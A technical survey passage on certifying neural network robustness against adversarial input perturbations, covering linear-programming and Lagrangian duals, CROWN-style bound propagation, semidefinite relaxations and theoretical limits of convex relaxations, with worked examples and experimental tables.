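The bound is of little use for the networks with standard training, certifying no image in three of the four cases. It is much tighter after robust training, because that training produces weights for which the relaxation works well. In the robust MNIST network, only a small share of neurons were unstable on a typical image, and about 90% of the neurons in the third layer were always off. When Wong and Kolter solved the linear program exactly for this network, the optimum was very close to the dual bound with fixed slopes.

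Robust training raises clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. A network can also have a tight bound and still classify poorly. In a series of HAR networks trained with ε from 0.05 to 1, the bound was at most 0.6 percentage points above the error under a one-step attack, but the clean error rose from 9.20% to 81.80%.

Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor and used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as standard training. Some runs failed to converge when they started at ε = 0.1. Starting at 0.05 and raising ε gradually over the first half of training solved this.

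### A dual for other activations

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, apply duality to the network's own nonconvex equations, without relaxing them first. Let φ be any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. They attach multipliers μᵢ to the equations zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and λᵢ to the equations hᵢ = φ(zᵢ), and maximize

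cᵀh_K + d + Σᵢ μᵢᵀ(zᵢ − Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ) + Σᵢ λᵢᵀ(hᵢ − φ(zᵢ))

with each variable confined to its interval and h₀ to the uncertainty set. This generalizes the two-neuron calculation of the previous section, and again any multipliers give an upper bound on the true worst loss.

The maximization is easy because it splits into independent pieces. The objective is linear in each entry of a hidden hᵢ, so the maximum is at one end of that entry's interval. It is also linear in the input, and the dual norm gives the maximum over a norm ball. Each entry of zᵢ requires maximizing μz − λφ(z) over z between l and u. For a ReLU, it is enough to compare the values at l, 0 and u. For a sigmoid, the maximum is either at l or u, or where φ(z)(1 − φ(z)) = μ/λ, which is a quadratic equation in φ(z).

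For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the best bound of this kind equals the optimum of the triangle relaxation, although their derivation doesn't use that relaxation. The two are equal because μz − λh is linear in (z, h), so its maximum doesn't change when the ReLU's graph is replaced by its convex hull, the triangle. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), Salman and colleagues extended the result in 2019 to any activation that acts on each neuron separately, under mild assumptions.

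The two duals differ in how one searches for good multipliers. Wong and Kolter's backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive layers together, so the bound is not convex in α. The bound of Dvijotham and colleagues is convex because it is a maximum of functions linear in (λ, μ), and its multipliers are unconstrained. A subgradient method can minimize it, and stopping at any time still gives a valid bound.

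They tested it on image classifiers with tanh and sigmoid activations, allowing 300 seconds for each pair of image and target class. The proven error was close to the error under attack for changes of up to about two of the 256 pixel levels. They also obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds for CIFAR-10, on a network trained with gradient attacks. On MNIST, networks trained to minimize their own bound had stronger guarantees at larger ε (ε = 0.1 is about 26 pixel levels).

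The same paper identifies a narrow case that can be solved exactly. If a network has one hidden layer and a smooth activation, and the perturbation lies in a small enough ℓ2 ball, a simple gradient iteration converges to the true worst case. For larger balls, the paper replaces the loss with its second-order approximation, which introduces an error of at most a constant times ε³. The S-lemma then exactly solves the resulting problem of maximizing a quadratic function over a ball.

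### Bound propagation as a choice of multipliers

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives the same computation without starting from a dual. Its method, CROWN, encloses each activation between two lines and substitutes these lines backwards from the output, using the upper line where a neuron's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For ReLUs, if the upper line is the chord and the lower line has slope α, the substitution is the backward pass above, and each choice of slopes is a feasible dual point. For tanh and sigmoid units, CROWN uses tangents and chords as the enclosing lines.

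CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses Wong and Kolter's slope. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's rule raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and took a little under twice the computing time. But the smallest area does not always give the smallest bound. In the example where both neurons support the correct class, the rule sets both slopes to 1 and gives a bound of 2ε, while Wong and Kolter's slope gives ε and the best slopes give 0.

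In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore optimize the slopes for each problem, a method now known as α-CROWN. They compute the derivative of the bound with respect to each slope α, take a gradient step, and then reset any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. This may not find the best slopes, but any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound. They credit Salman and colleagues with the result that, for fixed l and u, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's optimum.

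Optimizing the slopes can also give a tighter bound than that linear program, because l and u depend on the slopes used to compute them. Suppose the loss is the output of the earlier second-layer neuron, which receives h₁ + h₂ − 2.5ε, minus x₁, which a connection carries past the hidden layers. The neuron is always off, so the true maximum is ε. With slopes of 1/2, the lower limit on the neuron's input is −3.5ε, and a linear program built on the interval from −3.5ε to 0.5ε gives a bound of 1.25ε. Lowering those slopes to 0 raises the lower limit to −2.5ε and reduces the bound to about 1.17ε. A linear programming solver cannot make this improvement, because treating l and u as variables would make the problem nonlinear.

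This form also suits current hardware. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one backward pass takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient, and that a graphics processor can run many passes in parallel. In practice, according to LeCates and Wu's *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), the program first runs interval arithmetic to find the neurons that are already stable, then tightens the limits of the others with backward passes. It keeps separate slopes for upper and lower bounds on the output.

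Most leading verifiers now use bound propagation of this kind instead of solving the linear program for every bound. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. It combines optimized slopes with a search that splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases. Vibecheck, which came second, also optimizes slopes. PyRAT, in third place, instead relies on zonotopes, which are images of boxes under affine maps. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, came ninth. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and then α-CROWN, without splitting neurons.

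Most of these programs compute in floating-point arithmetic. LeCates and Wu point out that the guarantees of their own tool and other leading verifiers therefore hold only up to rounding error.

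## What does a semidefinite relaxation add?

The triangle relaxation limits the output of each neuron separately. In the two-neuron example, it allows both neurons to output 1.5ε at the input (ε, 0), where each actually outputs ε, so the linear bound reaches 3ε when the true maximum is 2ε. A semidefinite program can also constrain products of activations, which limits the combinations of outputs that several neurons can have.

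Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang published two semidefinite relaxations in 2018. One, which we will call the gradient SDP, bounds the gradient of the loss and applies to networks with one hidden layer. The other, which we will call the ReLU SDP, encodes the ReLUs directly and applies to networks with any number of layers.

### From the gradient to a quadratic problem

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, start from a network whose loss is

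L(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ) + constant.

As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the loss changes at the rate ∇Lᵀδ. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, this rate is at most ε‖∇L‖₁, because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. Therefore

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε · (largest ‖∇L‖₁ anywhere in the ball).

For a linear classifier the gradient is constant, and this is the exact formula from before. For a network, the largest gradient in the ball is needed because the gradient at x gives only a linear approximation. Training that makes only the gradient at x small can leave the loss sharply curved nearby.

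The gradient is Σⱼ sⱼaⱼwⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off. Not every on/off combination occurs in the ball, but allowing them all, along with every value of sⱼ between 0 and 1, can only raise the maximum. Writing the ℓ1 norm as a maximum over vectors t with entries between −1 and 1 gives the problem

maximize Σⱼ sⱼaⱼ(wⱼᵀt) over 0 ≤ sⱼ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1.

The substitution sⱼ = (1 + rⱼ)/2 makes every variable range from −1 to 1. With q = (1, t, r), the objective becomes ¼qᵀMq, where M is a symmetric matrix. Its entry for the pair (1, tᵢ) is the i-th entry of Σⱼaⱼwⱼ, its entry for the pair (tᵢ, rⱼ) is the i-th entry of aⱼwⱼ, and its entries for all other pairs are zero.

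Maximizing a quadratic function over a box is the form that MAX-CUT takes, and this version is NP-hard too. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore use the relaxation that Goemans and Williamson introduced for MAX-CUT in 1995. Since qᵀMq is linear in the matrix qqᵀ, they replace qqᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix P whose diagonal entries are at most 1:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (ε/4) · max { ⟨M, P⟩ : P positive semidefinite, every Pᵢᵢ ≤ 1 },

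where ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

### A dual that needs one eigenvalue

Solving an SDP at every training step would be too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues use its dual. Let D be the number of rows of M, which is one plus the number of inputs and hidden neurons. Let λ⁺ be the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(κ), or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. For any vector κ of D real numbers,

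**L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (ε/4) · [ D · λ⁺ + Σᵢ max(κᵢ, 0) ]**.

To see why any κ gives a valid bound, take any q with entries between −1 and 1 and write

qᵀMq = qᵀ(M − diag(κ))q + Σᵢ κᵢqᵢ².

The first term is at most λ⁺ times ‖q‖₂², and ‖q‖₂² is at most D. In the second term, each qᵢ² lies between 0 and 1, so κᵢqᵢ² is at most max(κᵢ, 0). The resulting bound is again an instance of weak duality. For nonnegative κ, Dλ⁺ is the amount the bound increases when every multiplier is raised by λ⁺, which is just enough to make diag(κ) − M positive semidefinite. Strong duality also holds because the identity matrix is strictly feasible, so the best κ makes the bound equal the SDP's optimum.

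In the two-neuron example, the gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). Its ℓ1 norm is twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, so it never exceeds 2. From the clean input 0, the quadratic problem therefore gives the true maximum of 2ε. The matrix M has five rows and its largest eigenvalue is √6, so κ = 0 gives a bound of 5√6/4 · ε, about 3.06ε. This bound certifies the network when the correct class scores 3.5ε. The best multipliers are 2 for the constant, 2 + √2 and √2 for t₁ and t₂, and √2 for each rⱼ, which make λ⁺ zero and lower the bound to (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε.

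### How loose the gradient bound is

Relaxing the quadratic problem to an SDP multiplies the optimum by at most Grothendieck's constant, as Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) prove in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. The exact value of this constant, which comes from functional analysis, is unknown. An upper bound of about 1.7822 dates from 1979, and *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2 log(1+√2)) − 10⁻⁵* (2026) improves on it slightly. Wang and colleagues also point out that, under the unique games conjecture, a hypothesis in complexity theory, it is NP-hard to guarantee a factor smaller than Grothendieck's constant for the matrix norm problem behind the SDP.

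The loss in practice can be much smaller. For an MNIST network with 16 hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues tried every on/off combination and found a largest gradient norm of 175.24. The SDP bound was 185.18, less than 6% higher, while the product of the weight matrices' norms was 578.54.

No such factor limits the error introduced by the two steps before the SDP. Suppose the loss is ReLU(wᵀx) − ReLU(wᵀx), which is always zero. The quadratic problem allows one neuron to be on while the other is off, so it gives a bound of ε‖w‖₁. The bound also does not depend on where the clean input lies. If we move the clean input of the two-neuron example to (−3ε, 0), both neurons are off throughout the ball and the true maximum is 0. The triangle method also gives 0, but the gradient SDP still gives 2.41ε.

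Because M depends only on the weights, the same SDP for each pair of classes works for every image. Once these SDPs are solved, certifying an image takes little more than computing its clean scores, whereas the linear programming dual needs new backward passes for each image.

### Training with the gradient bound

Raghunathan and colleagues add the bracketed dual expression to the training loss, with a separate κ for each of the 45 pairs of digits. Stochastic gradient descent then adjusts κ together with the weights. The main computation in each step is finding the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, which they do with an iterative method. To save time, they pick one class at random in each step and update only the nine pairs that contain it. The κ values from training gave certificates nearly as good as those from solving the SDPs in full. For a network trained another way, they had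 to solve the SDPs afterwards, which took about 10 minutes per pair and about eight hours in total.

Their network had 500 hidden neurons and misclassified 4.2% of clean MNIST test images. With ε = 0.1, a gradient attack raised the error to about 15%, and the certificate proved that no attack within the ball could raise it above 35%. Networks with the same architecture but ordinary penalties on weight size had error above 35% under an actual attack.

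The bound was far less informative for a network trained on gradient attacks. That network seemed robust because its error under attack was about 11%, but the certified limit on its error was much higher. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that the single hidden layer, more than the looseness of the bound, limited their own network's performance. Wong and Kolter's method, which appeared shortly after the first version of the Raghunathan paper, worked with deeper networks from the start.

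### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, removed the restriction to one hidden layer by describing each ReLU exactly before relaxing anything. If z is the input to a ReLU and h its output, then h = max(z, 0) is equivalent to

**h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0**.

The equation requires h to be 0 or z, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u on an input can also take a quadratic form, x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The adversary's problem then has a linear objective and only linear and quadratic constraints.

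The next step is to treat each product as a separate variable. The vector v contains the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden activations, and P = vvᵀ. Every activation and every product of two activations is an entry of P, so all the constraints are linear in P. The only remaining nonconvex condition is that P has rank one. Dropping it, while still requiring P to be positive semidefinite with a 1 in its first entry, relaxes the problem to an SDP.

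The proof of the S-lemma drops the same rank condition, and the relaxation is still exact because there is only one quadratic inequality. Here every neuron and every input adds a quadratic constraint, so the SDP generally gives only a bound.

For deeper networks, P includes the activations of all the layers. The network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on gradient attacks has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, so its matrix has 1,135 rows. They also use interval arithmetic to compute lower and upper limits on every hidden activation, and add these limits to the SDP as quadratic constraints. Without these limits, the SDP certified fewer than 10% of the test images.

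### One neuron as a problem about vectors

Any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of inner products between vectors, so we can replace the constant 1 with a unit vector **e**, and the numbers z and h with vectors **z** and **h**. The neuron's input z then becomes **z**·**e**, z² becomes ‖**z**‖², and zh becomes **z**·**h**. If all the vectors lie along **e**, these inner products are ordinary products and P has rank one. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, describes the relaxation as letting the vectors point in any direction, and shows that in a related attack problem it is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually not for several.

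The equation h(h − z) = 0 now requires **h** to be perpendicular to **h** − **z**. By Thales' theorem, **h** then lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to **z**. The centre of this sphere is **z**/2 and its radius is ‖**z**‖/2, so its highest point in the direction of **e** gives

**h**·**e** ≤ (**z**·**e** + ‖**z**‖)/2.

If **z** lies along **e**, the right side is (z + |z|)/2, which equals ReLU(z). For a fixed value of **z**·**e**, **z** gets longer as it tilts away from **e**, which allows a larger output. The quadratic form of the limits l and u bounds this length by requiring ‖**z**‖² ≤ (l + u)(**z**·**e**) − lu.

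For example, suppose a single neuron has l = −1 and u = 3, and its input is fixed at 1. The true output is 1. The top edge of the triangle allows outputs up to 3(1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. In the SDP, ‖**z**‖² can be as large as 2 + 3 = 5, so the output can reach (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. For one neuron in isolation, no convex relaxation can be tighter than the triangle. If l = −u, the limit on ‖**z**‖ is u, and the two upper bounds coincide.

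### Two neurons together

In the two-neuron example, both neurons' inputs range from −2ε to 2ε, so the triangle and the SDP agree on each neuron alone. Any difference in the total must come from how they combine the neurons. Let **x₁** and **x₂** be the vectors for the inputs, each of length at most ε. Adding the output limits for the two neurons gives

**h₁**·**e** + **h₂**·**e** ≤ **x₁**·**e** + ½(‖**x₁** + **x₂**‖ + ‖**x₁** − **x₂**‖).

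The first term on the right is at most ε. If both lengths could be 2ε at once, the rest would add 2ε, and the total would be the linear bound of 3ε. But the two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides **x₁** and **x₂**, so

‖**x₁** + **x₂**‖² + ‖**x₁** − **x₂**‖² = 2‖**x₁**‖² + 2‖**x₂**‖² ≤ 4ε².

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2ε, so the SDP's bound is **(1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε**. The SDP attains this bound when **x₁** = ε**e** and **x₂** has length ε and is perpendicular to **e**. The relaxed value of x₂ is then 0 and the relaxed value of its square is ε², which is impossible for a real number.

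The difference can determine whether a network can be certified. If the correct class scores 2.5ε, the linear program cannot certify the network, as the previous section showed, but the ReLU SDP bounds the loss by about −0.09ε, which proves that the network is safe.

The SDP relaxation is not always tighter than the linear one. At the clean input (−3ε, 0), where both neurons are always off and the linear bound is exactly 0, the ReLU SDP gives a bound of ε/3 because the vector **x₁** can tilt away from **e** and gain length, which allows each neuron a small positive output. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) also notes that the SDP is sometimes looser than the linear program. It describes a remedy from 2021 that adds the triangle's upper edge to the SDP as a linear constraint. The combined relaxation is at least as tight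 as either one alone.

### Random weights

For large random networks, the advantage of treating neurons jointly grows with the size of the network. Take d inputs between −1 and 1 and m hidden neurons without biases, and choose each first-layer weight to be +1 or −1 at random. Let the loss be the sum of the neurons' outputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that

- the linear program's optimum is at least md/2;
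- the ReLU SDP's optimum is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, with probability at least 1 − exp(−(m + d)).

Each neuron's input ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 its triangle in the linear relaxation allows an output of d/2. The relaxation also allows all m neurons to reach this output together.

For the SDP, summing the equations ‖**hᵢ**‖² = **hᵢ**·**zᵢ** over the neurons shows that the total squared length of the output vectors **hᵢ** is at most that of the input vectors **zᵢ**. The input total is at most ‖W‖²d, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix W can stretch a vector. The sum of the m outputs is at most √m times the square root of their total squared length, and hence at most √(md)‖W‖. For random signs, ‖W‖ is at most a constant times √m + √d with high probability, which gives the stated bound.

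For m = d = 1,600, the linear bound is at least 1,280,000. The matrix stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 80, so the SDP's bound is about 128,000 or less. A random input of +1s and −1s gives an output of about 0.4m√d, or 25,600, so the SDP's bound is within a factor of about five of the true maximum. For larger square networks, this factor stays about the same, while the linear bound gets steadily looser.

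This argument uses very little of the SDP. √(md)‖W‖ is an older bound that takes much less computation. It comes from multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a vector, and for random weights it is already tighter than the triangle relaxation. In the two-neuron example it gives 2.83ε, also less than 3ε. Trained weights are not random, so the comparison on real networks needs experiments.

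### Three certificates on three networks

Raghunathan and colleagues compared the bounds on three MNIST networks with ε = 0.1. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues had trained one of these with the gradient SDP, and Wong and Kolter had trained the other with their linear programming dual. The third was the network with three hidden layers, trained on gradient attacks without regard to any certificate. The table gives each network's error under attack and the proven upper bounds on its error, for the same 1,000 test images.

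| | Trained with gradient SDP | Trained with linear dual | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under gradient attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Upper bound from ReLU SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Upper bound from linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Upper bound from gradient SDP | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The linear program and the gradient SDP each gave a useful bound only for the network trained to minimize it. A bound of 97% is almost uninformative for a network whose error under attack is 15%. Training can tighten one relaxation without tightening another. On a typical image, only 20% of the neurons in the network trained with the linear dual could switch on or off, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient SDP. The linear program relaxes each of these unstable neurons to a triangle, so its bound loosens as their number grows. The gradient SDP bounds the gradient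 over all possible inputs, so it can be loose for a network whose gradients are small only near real images.

The ReLU SDP gave a bound of 20% or less on all three networks, although none of them had been trained for it. Its bound was tighter than the linear program's even on the network trained with the linear dual. For the network trained on attacks, the bound was 18% but the attack succeeded on only 9% of the images, which leaves another 9% that were neither certified nor successfully attacked. Under attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on the uncertified images and 4.5 on the certified ones, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the uncertified images.

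On a four-core processor, these certificates took about 25 minutes per image with the SDP and about 5 with the linear program. At the SDP's rate, 1,000 images would take more than 17 days on one machine. But an exact method does not necessarily do better in the time available. For the network trained with the gradient SDP, Raghunathan and colleagues report that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could only guarantee that the error was at most 30%.

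Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, later certified the same three networks on 500 test images, using a faster solver for an equivalent dual. The ReLU SDP's bounds on the error fell to 14.8%, 19.8% and 9.0%, close to the errors of 13.6%, 18.8% and 6.6% under their attack. They attribute most of the improvement to better limits on the activations, computed with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic. This suggests that crude limits, more than the missing rank condition, caused the gap in 2018. The linear program's bounds also improved, to 60.5%, 20.6% and 73.4%, but they remained much looser than the SDP's on the two networks that had not been trained for the linear program.

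## Can any convex relaxation be exact for ReLU networks?

A dual bound can exceed the true worst loss for three reasons, which the two-neuron example shows separately. The true maximum is 2ε. The linear program gives 3ε even with exact pre-activation bounds and the best multipliers, because it relaxes the neurons one at a time. Loosening the pre-activation bounds from −2ε and 2ε to −4ε and 4ε enlarges the triangles and raises the linear program's value to 5ε. Keeping the exact pre-activation bounds but setting every multiplier to zero gives a dual bound of 4ε.

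More computation can completely fix poor multipliers. Loose pre-activation bounds are harder to fix because they usually come from the same relaxation and inherit its errors. Neither better multipliers nor tighter bounds help with the first problem.

### The single-neuron barrier

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measures how much the first problem matters. It considers every relaxation that replaces an activation h = φ(z) with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on h, valid for l ≤ z ≤ u. The tightest such bounds enclose the convex hull of the activation's graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. This family includes interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's dual, and the dual that Dvijotham and colleagues derive directly from the network's equations. It excludes semidefinite relaxations,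 bounds based on how far each layer can stretch distances, and exact search.

No method in the family can beat the optimum of the relaxation with the tightest limits. For methods that relax first and then take a dual, this follows from weak duality. Salman and colleagues prove strong duality for the relaxed problem, including for curved activations if the limits have bounded slopes, so the best multipliers reach that optimum. Dvijotham and colleagues show that the dual of the nonconvex problem has the same best bound for ReLUs, and Salman and colleagues extend this to sigmoid, tanh and polynomial activations, and to max pooling over disjoint windows. Optimizing the slopes, as α-CROWN does, can't beat this optimum either, provided that each l and u in the linear program is the optimum of a linear program for that neuron.

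Computing the limit requires solving two linear programs per hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one per rival class. Salman and colleagues used a cluster of 1,000 nodes, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. The table gives their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact verifier is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit, so some rows give a range instead of an exact value.

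| Training | ε | Error under gradient attack | True error, from exact verifier | Bound from best linear program | Bound from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| standard | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| linear dual | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
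| linear dual | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

In the first row, better multipliers and pre-activation bounds lower the proven error by 8.7 percentage points, but the best linear program's bound still exceeds the true error by at least 12.9 points. For the network trained on attacks, the reduction is 9.8 points and the remaining gap is at least 27.2. In the last row, the fixed slopes cause almost all of the gap between proven and true error, and the relaxation itself adds only 0.3 points. That network had learned weights that suit the relaxation, but it misclassified 39% of clean images.

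In a second experiment, they used ten images from each dataset to estimate the largest ε that each method could certify. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on attacks, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that a gradient attack needed. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. Part of this gap may come from weaknesses in the attack.

One might try to avoid the barrier by choosing a different network that computes the same function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that this works for some functions of one variable. Every convex piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every interval. With two variables it fails even for max(x, y). The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between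 0 and 1, the triangle gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 1.5 although the maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. The failure is striking because the exact answer is easy to find. The function never decreases in either input, so its maximum over a box is its value at the upper corner.

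The term "single-neuron" needs some care here. The triangle describes a ReLU as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also relaxes one neuron at a time, but describes its output as a function of all the values that feed into it, and this is enough to pass the barrier. In the two-neuron example, each output then obeys an extra limit over the box:

h₁ ≤ ε + x₂ and h₂ ≤ ε − x₂.

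Adding them gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε, the exact maximum. For max(x, y), the corresponding inequality is ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which gives the exact maximum of 1. The next section describes how verifiers use such inequalities.

### Relaxing whole layers together

With one hidden layer, relaxing all the neurons jointly always gives the exact answer. The loss is linear in the hidden outputs, so replacing the set of possible hidden outputs with its convex hull doesn't change the maximum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study deeper networks using an idealized method that no practical verifier can match. It takes the exact convex hull of each layer's graph over the inputs that the relaxation of the previous layers allows.

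Even this method can fail, and one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show it. Adapting a network from their proof, let the first layer compute

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x).

As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (h₁, h₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns, and continues to (2, 1). Let the second layer compute the loss

¼ − |h₁ − 1| − |h₂ − ½|,

where two ReLUs make up each absolute value. Along the path, the two absolute values add up to at least ½. The true worst loss is therefore −¼, and the network is safe. But the convex hull of the path contains (1, ½), the midpoint of its two ends, where the loss is +¼. The relaxation of the second layer has to be valid for every point that the first layer's relaxation passes on, so it can't exclude this one. The bound is ¼ and proves nothing. Multiplying the loss by a large constant makes the error as large as we like.

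A relaxation that treated both layers as one block would give the exact answer here. To defeat larger blocks, Mao and colleagues insert layers between the two that pass their inputs on unchanged. If there are at least as many of these as a block has layers, no block can link what happens before them to what happens after them, and the false point (1, ½) survives. They count affine maps and ReLU steps as separate layers, so the network above has five. Suppose that each block covers 90% of the depth. A network of 60 layers is then deep enough, because it has 55 inserted layers and each block covers only 54. In general,

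**for any fraction α < 1 and any error T, there is a network whose bound exceeds its true worst loss by at least T, even if the relaxation takes exact convex hulls over blocks covering a fraction α of the layers.**

The theorem holds for any input polytope with more than one point. Mao and colleagues extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks and have checked their proofs by computer, using Lean. The theorem covers only relaxations built from blocks shorter than the whole network, so it is narrower than their name for it, a "universal convex barrier", suggests. With α = 1, the relaxation is the convex hull of the network's entire input-output graph, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding this hull is as hard as verification. The theorem also concerns networks constructed to make such relaxations fail, so it doesn't establish how large the error is for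 trained networks.

### When exactness returns

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the layer-by-layer method exact. The first is to rewrite the network. If m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y, one can append

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which leaves every output between m and n unchanged. The difference between these two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m. Because this is a pair of linear inequalities, it also holds on the convex hull of the layer's graph, so the relaxed output can't leave the true range. This construction needs m and n in advance, so it is useless as an algorithm. It does prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the layer-by-layer method bounds exactly, whereas the triangle fails for every network computing max(x, y).

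The second way is to split the input region into convex polytopes. Joint relaxation is exact on a piece if the piece's image is still a convex polytope at the input to each later ReLU layer. In the example above, splitting at x = 0 is enough. Each half of the interval maps to one straight segment, so the false midpoint disappears and the bound on both halves is −¼.

Many exact verifiers already split problems, but they usually split on whether a neuron is on or off and bound each piece with a single-neuron relaxation. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case, if the single-neuron method stops only when every neuron in a piece is stable. The difference can be exponential. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 by comparing one more input at a time, the single-neuron method needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces (1,024 for 11 inputs),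 while joint relaxation needs one. These counts don't include the work of computing the hulls, which can take a lot of computation in large layers.

### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

The ReLU SDP puts products of activations from all layers into one matrix, so the theorem about blocks doesn't apply to it. The SDP isn't always exact, since it gives 2.41ε in the two-neuron example. Zhang looked for conditions under which it is exact.

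In the vector picture of the previous section, the matrix has rank one when every vector in the solution lies along **e**, the unit vector that stands for the constant 1. Its entries then describe a real input and the activations it produces, so the solution is also optimal for the original problem. Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if this solution is unique, because when there are several, standard solvers tend towards one with the highest possible rank and could miss the rank-one solution. The optimal value is correct as long as a rank-one solution exists, and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this weaker condition.

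Zhang's theorems are about a least-squares version of the attack problem. The usual problem, as Zhang states it, is to find the smallest Euclidean change to a clean input x̂ that makes the margin zero or negative. The least-squares version is to find the smallest change that brings the last hidden layer's output within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ. If every output within ρ of ẑ is misclassified, the solution is a real attack, but there may be a smaller attack whose output lies farther than ρ from ẑ. The exact solution therefore gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest attack, while a certificate needs a lower bound. The two problems coincide only in the limit where ρ grows to infinity and the target moves away with it.

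For one neuron, the least-squares problem is to minimize |x − x̂| subject to |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. Zhang proves that the SDP is tight exactly when

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ / (1 − min(0, x̂/ẑ)).

With target ẑ = 1 and a clean input x̂ ≤ 0, the relaxation fails for radii 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. For x̂ = −1, this range is ½ ≤ ρ < 1. At ρ = 0.4, below this range, the nearest allowed input is 0.6, and the SDP gives the correct distance of 1.6. At ρ = 0.8, the nearest allowed input is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2, but the SDP gives about 1.04. Its solution replaces x with a vector of length 0.8 that is mostly perpendicular to **e**, with a component of −0.28 along **e**. The perpendicular part allows a positive output while the vector stays closer to the clean input. When ρ ≥ 1, the clean input already meets the target, so the distance is 0.

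For ρ below ẑ, the vectors **x** that the relaxation allows form a region bounded by a hyperboloid around the **e** axis. Solving the relaxation means finding the point in this region nearest to x̂**e**, and the relaxation is tight exactly when that point lies on the axis. Zhang's proof uses the S-lemma to determine when this happens.

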